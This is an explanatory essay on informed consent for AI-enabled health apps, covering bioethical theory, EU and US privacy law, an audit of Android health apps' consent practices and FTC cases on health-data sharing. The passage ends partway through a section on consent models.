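# Informed consent for AI-enabled health apps and data sharing

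## What does informed consent require, and what is a health app asking people to agree to?

Informed consent is a person's voluntary authorisation of something that someone else wants to do to them, or with information about them. It counts as informed only if the person is able to decide, has learned what matters to the decision, and has understood it. The idea developed in medicine, where doctors had long made the decisions and patients had complied. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) notes that ancient Greek medical ethics advised physicians to keep most things from the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011) traces the change to the twentieth century. In research, it was a reaction to abuses, above all the Nazi experiments, after which the Nuremberg Code declared voluntary consent "absolutely essential". In ordinary care, the assumption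 that the doctor knows best gradually gave way to letting patients decide.

The question now arises outside the clinic as well. A person who installs a period tracker or sets up a fitness watch sees a consent screen, the page or dialog where the company asks the user to agree, often before the product has done anything. The product often relies on a learning system, meaning software that gets its behaviour from training on data and may keep changing. The company may want to use the person's records to train the next version. No doctor is there to explain the page or check that the user understands it, and the user's tap may be the only record of the exchange.

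### The five elements and the two senses of consent

Bioethicists usually divide informed consent into five elements. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, list them as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. Disclosure means telling the person what is material rather than everything. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, count a risk as material if a reasonable patient needs to understand it to choose among the alternatives. Comprehension means that the person understands what was disclosed. Voluntariness means that nobody else controls the decision. Competence, also called capacity, is the ability to make this particular decision, and it comes in degrees. Someone may be able to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated one, or be able to decide this week but not next.

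The last element, authorisation, is the act of giving permission. Faden and Beauchamp think this requires more than compliance. A person who authorises something gives someone else the authority to act and takes on some of the responsibility for what follows. A child who submits to a punishment at school has not authorised it, and they think patients often submit to doctors in the same way.

Doctors have tended to treat informed consent as disclosure alone. Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what "informed consent" meant to them. Only 26 percent mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Yet disclosure is not strictly necessary, since a surgeon about to undergo a familiar operation can give well-informed consent without having the operation explained.

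Faden and Beauchamp's main contribution is to separate two meanings of "informed consent". The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally permits something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. The second is effective consent, which is any consent that satisfies the rules of a law or an institution. Such rules mostly govern the behaviour of the person asking, such as whether they obtained a signature, because that is easier to monitor than what the signer was thinking.

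Autonomous authorisation and legally valid consent can each occur without the other. In Faden and Beauchamp's example, Carol, aged nineteen, decides to give a kidney to her twin sister after years of expecting to be asked and detailed talks with the transplant team. Her authorisation is autonomous, but it has no legal effect because her state sets the age of consent to surgery at twenty-one. Conversely, a North Carolina statute treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the disclosure, even if the actual patient had not. A patient who had learned nothing could still count as consenting if a reasonable person would have agreed when informed.

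A tap on "I agree" may satisfy the applicable rules even when the user does not know what she has permitted.

Faden and Beauchamp judge consent rules by the standard of autonomous authorisation, but they compare sets of rules rather than demand a particular pass rate. Other things being equal, the better set produces more autonomous authorisations, turns away fewer people who have really decided (false negatives, such as Carol), and lets through fewer who have not (false positives). Efficiency, patients' welfare and fairness to professionals may justify rules that fall short, but whoever defends the shortfall bears the burden of proof. A consent screen that anyone can pass with one tap will produce few false negatives but probably a great many false positives.

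Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, challenge the view that consent to clinical research is valid only when it is an autonomous authorisation, and propose fairness between the parties as the test instead. Under their test, some consents would be valid even if the person did not fully understand the facts. But a company that hides the sale of health records deep in its terms would fail this test too, because it has not dealt fairly with its users.

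### One user and the path of her data

Petra, an invented user, is thirty-four and sleeps badly. Her watch records her heart rate and sleep, and she types the dates of her periods into the app that came with it. The app uses this data to give her advice, such as when to go to bed and which nights of the month are likely to be worse. This is the primary use of her data, meaning the use that provides the service she asked for.

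Petra's records have three other possible uses. A hospital would like them for a study of sleep and the menstrual cycle, the company would like to train its next model on them, and advertisers would pay to reach her with sleep remedies or fertility tests. All three are secondary uses, meaning later uses for another purpose. Training is hard to classify because a company can describe a better model as part of the service. Fitting a model to Petra's own nights to advise her is primary use, but training a general product on her records is secondary, since the advice she gets tonight does not depend on it. People may also not foresee such uses. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who agrees to diabetes research and does not foresee that the data could help train algorithms for unrelated conditions,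 or for commercial products.

Her data typically travel as follows.

1. Sensors in the watch pick up pulse and movement without her doing anything; the cycle dates she enters by hand. The sleep record is already an estimate, which software computes from the sensor readings. Phones and watches can also collect location and browser activity passively, as Ryan, Hogg and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, note.

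2. The watch sends its readings to the app on her phone. For some functions the data could stop here.

3. The app uploads them to the company's server. From this point the company holds a copy, and what happens to it depends on the company's conduct and security.

4. The company may pass data on to third parties: contractors who store or analyse them, researchers, advertisers. Terms of use for commercial health apps may provide for the release or sale of identifiable personal data, according to Schairer, Rubanovich and Bloss (2018), in *How Could Commercial Terms of Use and Privacy Policies Undermine Informed Consent*.

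5. Software draws inferences, for example that Petra is under stress or may be pregnant. Pistilli and Trevelin distinguish data collected about a person from data generated about them, and observe that privacy notices typically cover the former and often leave out the latter.

6. Her records enter a training set and shift the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Deleting the original records does not undo that.

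The order varies. An app can draw inferences on the phone before any data leaves it, and a third party may train its own model.

Ryan and colleagues interviewed 21 people who use such apps, and all 21 talked about what data the apps collect and how companies use and share it. Participants cared about knowing, among other things, what types of data an app collects and how those data will be used in the future. The sample was small and young (aged 20 to 36), and the interviews took place in August and September 2022, before most people had tried a general-purpose chatbot.

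### Four agreements behind one tap

Suppose that Petra saw one screen and one button when she set up the watch. That button may cover up to four separate agreements. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity in surgery, where "consent for medical AI" can refer to the operation itself, to the part AI plays in the advice, or to the processing of the patient's data. A commercial app also asks users to accept a contract, and sometimes to join a research study.

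The terms of service are a contract that sets out what the company owes Petra and, more often, what it does not. Faden and Beauchamp point out that documents outside medicine and research almost always use a term like "express written consent" rather than informed consent. The difference matters because a contract can generally bind someone who never read it. Petra also cannot negotiate the terms. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, describe much clinic paperwork as "front-door consent", which patients must accept or go without care there. App terms work the same way, though more is at stake for someone who has come to depend on a watch than for someone who merely wants one.

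If the hospital enrols Petra in a study, an ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) will often require a consent form that explicitly states the risks, including risks to privacy, and explains how the researchers will protect confidentiality. But the hospital's promises cover only what the hospital does. Schairer and colleagues stress that when a study relies on a commercial device, the company may be the first to collect the data, and participants must accept its terms to join. A study that Bloss led required participants to accept up to five sets of terms in addition to the approved consent form. Ethics committees could in theory review those terms, but they may lack the expertise, and companies resist changing documents that exist to limit their legal exposure. Fitabase, a firm that links academic researchers to Fitbit data, suggests some partial workarounds: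 setting up anonymous accounts, not collecting GPS data and deleting data on a schedule.

The third agreement covers who may collect, store, share and analyse Petra's records, and for which purposes. Data-protection law governs this agreement more directly than the others, and under EU and UK law consent is only one of several lawful bases, or legal grounds, for data processing.

Finally, Petra agrees to let an algorithm advise her. This is the closest of the four agreements to consent in a doctor's surgery, because the advice may change what she does about her health. Its legal status is often unclear. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, observe that a wellness app may shape health decisions even though no regulator treats it as a medical device.

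Petra could sensibly accept the contract and the advice, give the hospital her records, and refuse model training and advertising. A single button cannot record that choice, so if she presses it, the company learns only that she wanted to use the watch.

### What she should know about the algorithm

Most writing on this subject concerns doctors who use AI, and it starts with whether the law requires them to tell patients. For example, a doctor might recommend surgery to a man with prostate cancer and explain it carefully, but not mention that a machine-learning system produced the recommendation. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that US law would generally not hold the doctor liable for leaving this out. Doctors do not have to list the journal articles and medical-school lectures behind their judgement, and AI looks like another input of this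 kind.

Cohen sees a stronger case for disclosure when the patient asks, when nobody can explain how the AI system reaches its results, when it plays an outsized role in the decision, or when a hospital adopted it to cut costs. These exceptions rest on analogies with older cases. For instance, a doctor who follows the system automatically starts to resemble a surgeon who lets someone else perform the operation without the patient's agreement. Cohen doubts how far these analogies apply. Doctors recommend aspirin without telling patients they can't explain how it works, and nobody calls that a breach of informed consent. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, still find the law uncertain. The legal scholar Sara Gerke, in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), likewise sees no duty to disclose in most cases.

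European law now goes further. According to the European Commission's summary, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know whenever they interact directly with an AI system. The law firm CMS notes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. Santangelo and colleagues report that Italy requires disclosure whenever a patient's care involves AI. If Petra's app includes a chatbot, its provider must therefore ensure that users in the EU know they are talking to one. It is less clear that a sleep score on a watch face counts as an interaction.

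A patient learns little from being told only that software is involved. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (2026) argues that disclosure should describe what the AI does in a person's care and which decisions remain under human control. Cohen lists possible disclosures, including whether a regulator has reviewed the system, how often it raises false alarms or misses something, and how the doctor uses it. Santangelo and colleagues add its purpose, its limitations, the alternatives and how data are handled. Some systems assess people with no clinician in between, such as the symptom-checking chatbots that many Ghanaians reach by phone. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) want users of these systems to know that the assessment is automated, how confident the system is, and how to get a human to check it.

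For Petra, this might take a few sentences. She would learn that the app estimates her sleep from pulse and movement and predicts her next period from past dates. She would also learn how many days off the predictions are on average, and that the error is larger for women with irregular cycles. Finally, she would be told that no clinician looks at the results and that she should see one if certain symptoms appear. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (2025) proposes a layered format for clinics that would also suit a small screen: one sentence for everybody, a thirty-second "AI Fact Label" with the intended use and main limitations, and a fuller explanation for those who want it.

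Ethicists and clinicians disagree about whether patients should always be told about AI. *Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows* (2025) calls for a law requiring notification whenever AI is used in a patient's care. The law review article *Race in the Machine* argues on grounds of justice that people of colour have a claim to know when medical AI is managing their health, because it probably encodes centuries of unequal treatment. The public seems to favour notification. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), a summary of work by Michelle Mello and colleagues, cites surveys in which 60% of US adults would be uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified.

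Those figures are weaker evidence than they look because, under US law, what matters is whether a fact would affect a reasonable patient's decision, and people may want to know many things that would not change what they do. Cohen suggests a better test, giving people the same recommendation with and without the fact about AI and seeing whether their choices differ. Even this test has limits, because "reasonable" is partly a moral standard and attitudes will shift as AI becomes ordinary.

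The argument against telling people everything is that it may harm them. Long lists of risks make the serious ones hard to pick out, and Cohen worries that patients might reject good advice merely because AI contributed to it. In the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), patient advocates and ethicists tended to favour notifying patients, while physicians feared overloading them. One participant asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for their choice of suture. Patients also disagree with one another. One patient in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) said, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me," while another wanted to know how far AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

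Mello and colleagues propose sorting the cases by two factors, as the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* describes their framework: the risk of physical harm from the tool and how much the patient can act on the information. They designed the framework for tools that a clinician oversees, but it gives a fairly clear answer for apps. Petra can act on what she learns by ignoring the advice or deleting the app. The risk of harm is slight for a suggested bedtime but serious if she relies on the cycle predictions to avoid pregnancy. The suture comparison is also much weaker here, because it assumes a surgeon who understands the suture and is responsible for choosing it.

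Spector-Bagdady and London raise a different objection, which better wording would not resolve. They accept that a person may reasonably choose whether to talk to a mental health chatbot, but they see a hospital's automatic warning for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as part of the hospital's infrastructure, which individual patients should not have to accept or decline. In both cases, though, there must first be evidence that the tool is safe, effective and fair. If Petra's company has no good evidence that its cycle predictions work, telling her so and getting her to tap "agree" does not make it acceptable to offer them.

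## When must a health app ask for consent, and do apps comply?

EU law prohibits companies from processing data about someone's health unless an exception applies, and for a commercial app the exception is usually the user's explicit consent. US federal law has no general consent requirement, so a company outside the health-care system may mostly collect and share the same data as long as it does not deceive people or treat them unfairly. Some states, particularly Washington, require more, and a bill in the Senate would add federal limits.

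### What counts as consent under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Under Article 3, it also covers companies with no office in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there, even for free, or monitor their behaviour there. For example, if Petra lives in Lisbon, a Californian firm that tracks her sleep is covered on both grounds.

Article 4 defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 and the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the regulation, explain these terms further.

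Consent is freely given only if the person can refuse or later withdraw it without suffering for it. Courts and regulators must pay particular attention to whether the company requires users to consent to data processing that its service does not need. So if the sleep app will not open until Petra accepts targeted advertising, her consent is probably invalid.

Consent is specific if it attaches to stated purposes. The recitals presume that consent is not free when a company bundles together operations that people could sensibly have accepted or refused one by one. This is a serious problem for the single button on Petra's watch app, which covered advice, research, model training and advertising at once. (A related rule, purpose limitation, restricts what a company may later do with data it collected for something else.)

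For Petra's consent to be informed, she must at least know who is processing her data and for what purposes, and the company must tell her that she can withdraw her consent. Consent must also be unambiguous, so silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count. The company must make the request in plain language and keep it separate from other matters, so a sentence in the middle of the terms of service is not enough. It must also keep proof that she consented and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

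None of this obliges anyone to check that Petra understood. These are rules for what Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent.

Health data get a stricter rule. Article 9 prohibits processing health data, along with genetic data and data about a person's sex life, with ten exceptions. The first is explicit consent for one or more specified purposes. The regulation does not define "explicit", but European regulators take it to mean an express statement. When Petra types in the date of her period, she takes a clear affirmative action but states nothing about what the company may do with the date. Ticking an empty box beside "I agree that the company may use my cycle dates to predict my next period" would be explicit consent.

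### When an EU app can do without consent

Consent is one of six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the "legitimate interests" of the company or a third party, where the person's interests do not override them. Of these, commercial apps rely mostly on contract and legitimate interests. The company needs Petra's email address to run her account, and the contract covers that. Asking for her consent would be misleading, since she could not refuse and still have an account.

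To process health data, a company needs both a lawful basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9, which has no exception for contract or legitimate interests. Most of the Article 9 exceptions have little to do with a sleep tracker. They cover employment law, emergencies in which the person cannot consent, legal claims, charities and churches that keep records on their members, and public-health threats. The exception for medical diagnosis and treatment applies only when a professional bound by secrecy, or someone with a similar duty, is responsible for the data. A video-consultation service with doctors on its staff might rely on it, but Petra's app has no clinician. The research exception requires a basis in EU or national law, with safeguards. It might help the hospital that wants to study Petra's sleep. The European Health Data Space, a newer EU regulation, will create another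 route for such reuse.

Explicit consent is therefore the watch company's only remaining option, for both the sleep advice and the advertising. However, not everything a wellness app stores is clearly health data. A heart-rate record or a list of period dates is, but a single day's step count is more debatable.

The ePrivacy Directive, an older law, also requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device or reads information from it, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested. This rule, which is behind cookie banners, applies to phones too, so an app that reads a phone's advertising identifier to target ads generally has to ask first, even if it never handles health data.

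### The GDPR amendments under negotiation

Parts of this may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive through the Digital Omnibus package. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament has not yet settled its position, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to do so in February 2027. Only then can the institutions negotiate a final text. As of December 2026, the existing rules still apply.

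The most contested proposal was to change the definition of personal data, because the GDPR does not apply to data outside that definition. The Commission proposed that data should not automatically count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. If Petra's company had replaced her name with a code and passed her records to a firm that did not hold the key, the GDPR, including the need for consent, might not have applied to that firm. In February the EU's data-protection authorities, EDPB and EDPS (2026), urged lawmakers to reject the change because it risked "significantly weakening individual data protection". White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council has kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes.

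On AI training, the Council is closer to the Commission. According to Rudl, it would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train models on personal data, and people would have a right to object. Many companies already treat legitimate interest as sufficient for ordinary data. The Council's position would settle that question in their favour and leave users to opt out.

Health data would still get more protection. According to a note from the presidency of the Council of the EU, the Commission's proposed AI exemption covers sensitive data only if the company does not aim to process them and some remain in the material anyway. A chatbot developer whose training text happens to include people's remarks about their migraines could use the exemption, but Petra's company could not, because it intends to process her cycle dates. White describes the Council's version as adding safeguards for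 the use of sensitive data in AI training, so the exact limits of the exemption may still change.

The Council would also let apps and websites skip the ePrivacy consent request for a few more purposes, including audience measurement and device security. Rudl does not list advertising among these purposes.

### Why US health privacy law misses most apps

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies only to certain institutions, though many Americans assume it protects health information wherever it is. Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center lists these institutions as health-care providers, health plans, the clearinghouses that process claims, and the contractors they hire. HIPAA therefore protects a pharmacy's list of a customer's prescriptions, but not the same list in the app the customer used to find a coupon. Inside Privacy's *U.S. Senate Introduces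 the Health Information Privacy Reform Act* describes the same limit using the statute's terms, "covered entities" and their "business associates".

If a woman in the United States reads the dates from her period-tracking app to her gynaecologist, HIPAA protects the note in her medical file but not the data in the app. Moving data the other way is riskier, because when a patient asks a hospital to send her records to an app, HIPAA usually stops protecting that copy once it arrives. Even within the health-care system, HIPAA lets hospitals use records for treatment, payment and their own operations without asking the patient, though it requires written authorisation for most marketing and for selling the data.

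For health apps that HIPAA does not cover, the main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception is easier to prove because the FTC can compare a company's promises with its conduct, which gives companies a reason to promise little. The FTC has also argued that sharing health data for advertising without express consent is unfair even if the company broke no promise. That position comes close to requiring companies to ask, though the leading cases have ended in settlements rather than court rulings on the question.

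The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, which dates from 2009, applies to health records that HIPAA does not cover. After a breach, a company must notify the people affected, the FTC and sometimes the news media. Amendments that took effect in July 2024 confirm that a breach includes a company's own disclosure of data without the user's authorisation, as well as theft by hackers. They also make clear that the rule covers health apps that can draw information from more than one source, which would include Petra's, since it combines sensor readings with dates she types. The rule does not require a consent screen, but a company that shares data without authorisation and fails to give notice faces civil penalties.

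Washington's My Health My Data Act goes much further. Wilson Sonsini's *Senator Cassidy Introduces Sweeping Health Privacy Bill* notes that the act protects "consumer health data" held by companies outside HIPAA. It has applied to larger companies since March 2024 and to small ones since June 2024. Companies need consent to collect this data unless they must collect it to provide something the consumer requested. Sharing the data requires separate consent, with a similar exception, and selling it requires a signed authorisation that expires after a year. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and consumers can sue.

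For Petra's company, Washington and the EU differ most on primary use. In Seattle it could compute her sleep score without a consent screen because she asked for the score, but in Lisbon it would need her explicit consent. Both laws would probably require the company to ask before training a general product on her records, although in Washington it could try to argue that the training is necessary for the service.

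U.S. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, S. 3097, in November 2025. The committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 July 2026, and Cassidy reported an amended version to the Senate on 4 August (U.S. Congress, *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, 2026). IFEBP, a benefits association that tracks the bill, lists it on the Senate's calendar and shows no vote by either chamber.

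The bill would leave most of the detail to regulators. According to the Senate HELP Committee's section-by-section summary, *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, the Department of Health and Human Services would consult the FTC and write privacy, security and breach rules for health apps, wearable platforms and similar companies. The rules would limit how these companies use and disclose data, give individuals rights over their data, and carry penalties modelled on HIPAA's. Companies that receive medical records at a patient's request would have to warn the patient that HIPAA no longer applies and get the patient's authorisation before selling the records. The department would also issue guidance on how much health data AI developers may use under HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard. Stricter state laws such as Washington's would generally remain in force.

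It is hard to tell how often an app would have to ask Petra for consent. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) tells companies that the committee revised the privacy, security and enforcement provisions, and the regulations do not exist yet. If the regulations follow HIPAA closely, they may allow much processing without consent while forbidding some of what apps now do.

### An audit of 10,000 Android apps

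The most extensive recent attempt to check what apps do is by Myers, De Carli and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Diagnosis*. They wanted to know whether health apps request access they do not need, whether they ask for consent, and whether they then stay within it. (They took the three questions from LINDDUN, a framework for listing privacy threats.)

They first defined "health app", since app-store categories are unreliable. Two annotators labelled 5,000 apps using a definition adapted from the World Health Organization, which covers health monitoring, disease management, telemedicine and medication tracking. The researchers trained a language model on these labels and used it to identify 10,688 health apps from 500,000 app descriptions, with about 95% accuracy. They downloaded the apps, all free, between March and May 2024, so the results describe software now more than two years old.

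Myers and colleagues compared the permissions each app requests with those its description would lead a user to expect. Every Android app includes a file declaring the permissions it may use, such as access to the camera or the user's location. A second language model, trained on sentences that people had labelled with the permissions they implied, predicted which permissions each description justified. The declared permissions that the model did not predict made up the app's gap. By this test, 69.15% of apps requested at least one permission unrelated to their stated purpose, and the median gap was two permissions. One app with over 163 million downloads was described as a fitness tracker with step counts and health tips, but it requested access to call logs and contacts.

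To study consent, the researchers installed the apps on three Pixel phones, waited 12 seconds, and took a screenshot. Software extracted the text and searched it for privacy and consent terms in 43 languages. An automated tool then pressed buttons for 150 seconds and granted every permission, while the researchers recorded each app's network traffic and system logs. They looked for nine identifiers, including the phone's advertising ID, the email address of its app-store account and the hardware numbers of its radios. Only 3,599 apps, about a third of the collection, ran successfully.

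When an app showed a consent form, the researchers recovered its full text, usually from the app's code, and used another model to find which of the nine identifiers the form mentioned. An app failed if they saw it collect an identifier that was missing from the form. One companion app with over a million downloads collected the advertising ID even though its consent dialog did not mention it.

The headline results have different denominators:

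| What Myers and colleagues measured | Apps examined | Apps with the problem or feature |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a permission its description does not justify | 10,036 | 6,936 (69%) |
| Shows consent wording on the first screen | 3,599 | 253 (7%) |
| Shows no such wording and collects the advertising ID | 3,346 | 249 (7%) |
| Shows such wording but collects an unmentioned identifier | 253 | 18 (7%) |

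As the table shows, Myers and colleagues could look for consent forms only in the 3,599 apps that ran, out of 10,688. They detected 254 distinct forms, but one was a false alarm. The remaining 253 correspond to 7% of the apps that ran, and the other 3,346 apps are the "nearly 93%" with no form. Measured against all 10,688 apps, the 254 detections would be just over 2%.

### What the 93% can support

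The 93% of health apps that showed no consent request may still ask for consent later, because the screenshot was taken after 12 seconds, before anyone had created an account. Many apps open with a logo or a welcome page and ask for agreement at sign-up, which is arguably the better moment, since the user has not yet entered any health data. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this initial stage. They inspected the forms the software detected and found the single false alarm, but they report no similar check of the screens where it detected nothing. Some apps also show consent requests only to visitors from countries that require them, so the location of the test phones could have affected the results.

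The figure also overstates compliance, because 152 of the 253 apps that passed showed only a link to a privacy policy, which is not a request for consent under the GDPR. Only the other 101, less than 3% of the apps that ran, showed any text about data on the first screen. It is unknown how many of these offered a real choice.

A missing consent form doesn't necessarily break the law. Myers and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they describe the 93% as directly violating requirements such as the GDPR's. The GDPR does not apply to an app that neither serves nor monitors people in the EU and whose maker has no establishment there. An app that keeps everything on the phone may never send the company any personal data. For ordinary data, the company may have a lawful basis other than consent. The researchers reply that European decisions have consistently treated consent as the only acceptable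 basis for behavioural advertising and tracking. That is a good argument about apps that track people for advertising, but it doesn't apply to other apps.

The stronger evidence is therefore the 249 apps that collected the advertising ID without having shown any consent wording. They make up 7% of the apps without a form, though elsewhere the paper gives 356, which would be 11%. One of them, an abdominal-exercise app, had more than 177 million downloads. Not all of these are proven violations, since the phones may have been outside the EU and an app can use the ID for something other than ads. But in Europe, a company that reads the ID for advertising before asking for consent has little defence.

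However, this number probably understates the problem. The researchers tracked nine identifiers but did not check where apps sent health information, such as a period date or a diagnosis. Two and a half minutes of automated tapping will also miss much of what an app does over months of use.

Among the 253 apps with a consent form, Myers and colleagues observed only 21 collecting the advertising ID and one collecting an email address, and in 18 of these 22 instances the form had not mentioned that data. They infer from the "1 in 14" figure that developers who ask for consent generally keep to it, but the rate is low mainly because they observed so few of these apps collecting anything. These numbers are too small to generalise from safely, but they do not support the idea that a consent form describes what an app collects.

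The permissions result covers far more apps but also needs careful interpretation. A declared permission is only a request, and Android asks the user before granting access to the camera, microphone or location. The store description may also leave out a legitimate function. For example, an app that shows incoming calls on a paired watch needs the call log or contacts, even if its description doesn't mention calls. The paper reports that 52.9% of apps made an unjustified request for location. This is probably too high, because the underlying count includes 10,914 location requests from about 10,000 apps, so some apps must appear twice, perhaps because Android has separate permissions for precise and approximate location. The overall 69% does not have this problem and is decent evidence that users cannot predict from the description which permissions an app will request.

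A share of apps also doesn't translate into a share of users. Half of the apps had roughly 2,000 installs or fewer, while the top 5% accounted for 92% of downloads. The most popular apps had smaller permission gaps, averaging 1.24 permissions against 2.79 for apps with under 10,000 installs. Myers and colleagues also report that popular apps show consent forms more often, but the rates they give are below 5% for every popularity group, which cannot average to 7% overall. That finding is best ignored until someone explains the discrepancy.

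Earlier audits found similar failures. A 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, cited by Myers and colleagues, found consent notices in only 5.5% of Android apps in general. The two studies are not independent evidence, because Myers and colleagues adapted their method and list of consent terms from the earlier one, so both would probably miss the same consent requests. The closest predecessor on health apps is a 2021 study by Tangari and colleagues in the BMJ, which compared the behaviour of more than 15,000 health apps with their privacy policies. Myers and colleagues object that it could not inspect some encrypted traffic and that it relied on app-store categories, in which they found that almost 30% of apps were not really health apps.

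### What companies told users and what they shared

Investigators with access to a company's documents can establish what happened to the health data, which an outside audit cannot. The four best-known US cases concern companies that did make statements about privacy. All four settled with the FTC, so what follows is largely the agency's account. Only the events at Flo also came before a jury, in a private lawsuit.

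GoodRx, which helps people find discounts on prescription drugs, had promised users that it would not share their health information with advertisers. According to the FTC, it nevertheless sent information about users' prescriptions and health conditions to Facebook, Google and others. The FTC said it also compiled lists of people who had bought particular drugs, such as blood-pressure medicines, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to show them advertisements. In 2023 GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million in the FTC's first case under the Health Breach Notification Rule. The breach was the company's own decision to share the data, not a hack. The Petrie-Flom Center points out that HIPAA did not apply to GoodRx.

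BetterHelp, an online therapy service, asks new users to fill in a questionnaire about their mental health. The FTC alleged that the company told users their answers would stay private between them and their counsellor, but then gave Facebook, Snapchat and other advertising firms their email addresses and, in some cases, disclosed that they had been in therapy before. Facebook could match the addresses to accounts and show advertisements to people who resembled BetterHelp's clients. The company agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million, which the FTC used for refunds.

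This case shows why a list of "data types" can mislead. Whether an email address is health information depends on where it came from. When a therapy company sends one to Facebook, it reveals that the owner has probably sought therapy. The advertising IDs in the audit can also reveal health information if the recipient can tell which app sent them.

Cerebral, a telehealth company that treated depression, anxiety and other conditions, advertised its services as safe, secure and discreet. The FTC alleged that tracking tools on its website and apps passed the data of nearly 3.2 million people to companies including LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. The data included names, medical and prescription histories, and insurance details. Cerebral's privacy policies mentioned sharing, but according to the FTC, the company buried the relevant passages in dense text. Myers and colleagues report that the sharing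 took place between October 2019 and January 2023 and that the penalty was $7 million. A user who clicked through those policies would have recorded their agreement, but the FTC did not accept that this made the sharing honest.

The Flo case is the closest to Petra's. Flo is a period tracker whose privacy policy promised not to share information about users' cycles, pregnancies or symptoms with outsiders. But the app contained software from Facebook, Google and other companies that recorded what users did in it. Flo's developers had given these "app events" descriptive names, so when a woman entered the week of her pregnancy, the event's name could reveal that she was pregnant. The software sent these names to those companies along with her phone's advertising ID. Flo settled with the FTC in 2021 without paying a fine, and agreed to get users' consent before sharing their health information.

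Users also brought a class action, *Frasco v. Flo Health*, which reached a federal jury in California in the summer of 2025. The August verdict was against Meta, Facebook's parent company, under a California law against eavesdropping on confidential communications. Google and Flo had settled by then. Meta had written the tracking software and received the data, but had no consent screen of its own in the app. The jury found that Meta had recorded the women's communications without their consent, even though they had all gone through Flo's sign-up process. Myers and colleagues describe the verdict as a finding that the tracking broke the app's own privacy policy, but they omit that it was against Meta.

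## Which consent models exist, and how does each work?

A hospital or company can ask permission for one use or many, and it can ask once or repeatedly. Most consent models in the literature come from biobanks, which store samples and health records for studies that nobody has planned yet. Biobanks usually have an ethics committee and a reason to keep participants for decades, but Petra's watch company may have neither.

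*Patient Perspectives and Preferences for Consent in the Digital Health Context* (Kassam, Ilkina and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 studies, 40 of which did not report the consent model.

### Specific consent and broad consent

Under specific consent, a person agrees to one project that the researchers have described. This model goes back to the Nuremberg Code and the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki (1964). If the hospital uses it for its sleep study, Petra reads what the study is about, which of her records the researchers need and what could go wrong. The hospital keeps her signature and the version of the text she saw. If the same researchers later want her records for a study of heart disease, they ask her again.

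The advantage is that Petra can judge the use itself. In *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, Ploug and Holm (2017) point out that this lets people object to a project's purpose, its methods or the interests behind it, as well as protect themselves from harm. But asking again is slow and expensive, and researchers lose participants they can no longer reach. Repeated requests also cause consent fatigue, in which people stop engaging with them. Ploug and Holm also describe routinisation, a related problem in which people accept or refuse out of habit.

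Under broad consent, a person agrees once to a range of future uses not yet specified, usually overseen by a committee. Biobanks turned to it because they could not describe future studies when people enrolled. Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic consent*, describe participants as agreeing to the "rules of the game". Petra would read about the kinds of research the biobank allows, who approves access and how it protects her records. The biobank would record her agreement, and a committee would decide whether each new study fell within its terms, without asking her again. Some biobanks, including UK Biobank, send participants regular news.

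One such decision can support hundreds of studies. Ploug and Holm think it can still be informed, because it can rest on general information about future research. That is plausible for facts Petra can learn now, such as who sits on the committee and whether companies may apply, but less so for uses nobody has thought of, because she cannot weigh them. If she later dislikes one study, her only option may be to leave the biobank.

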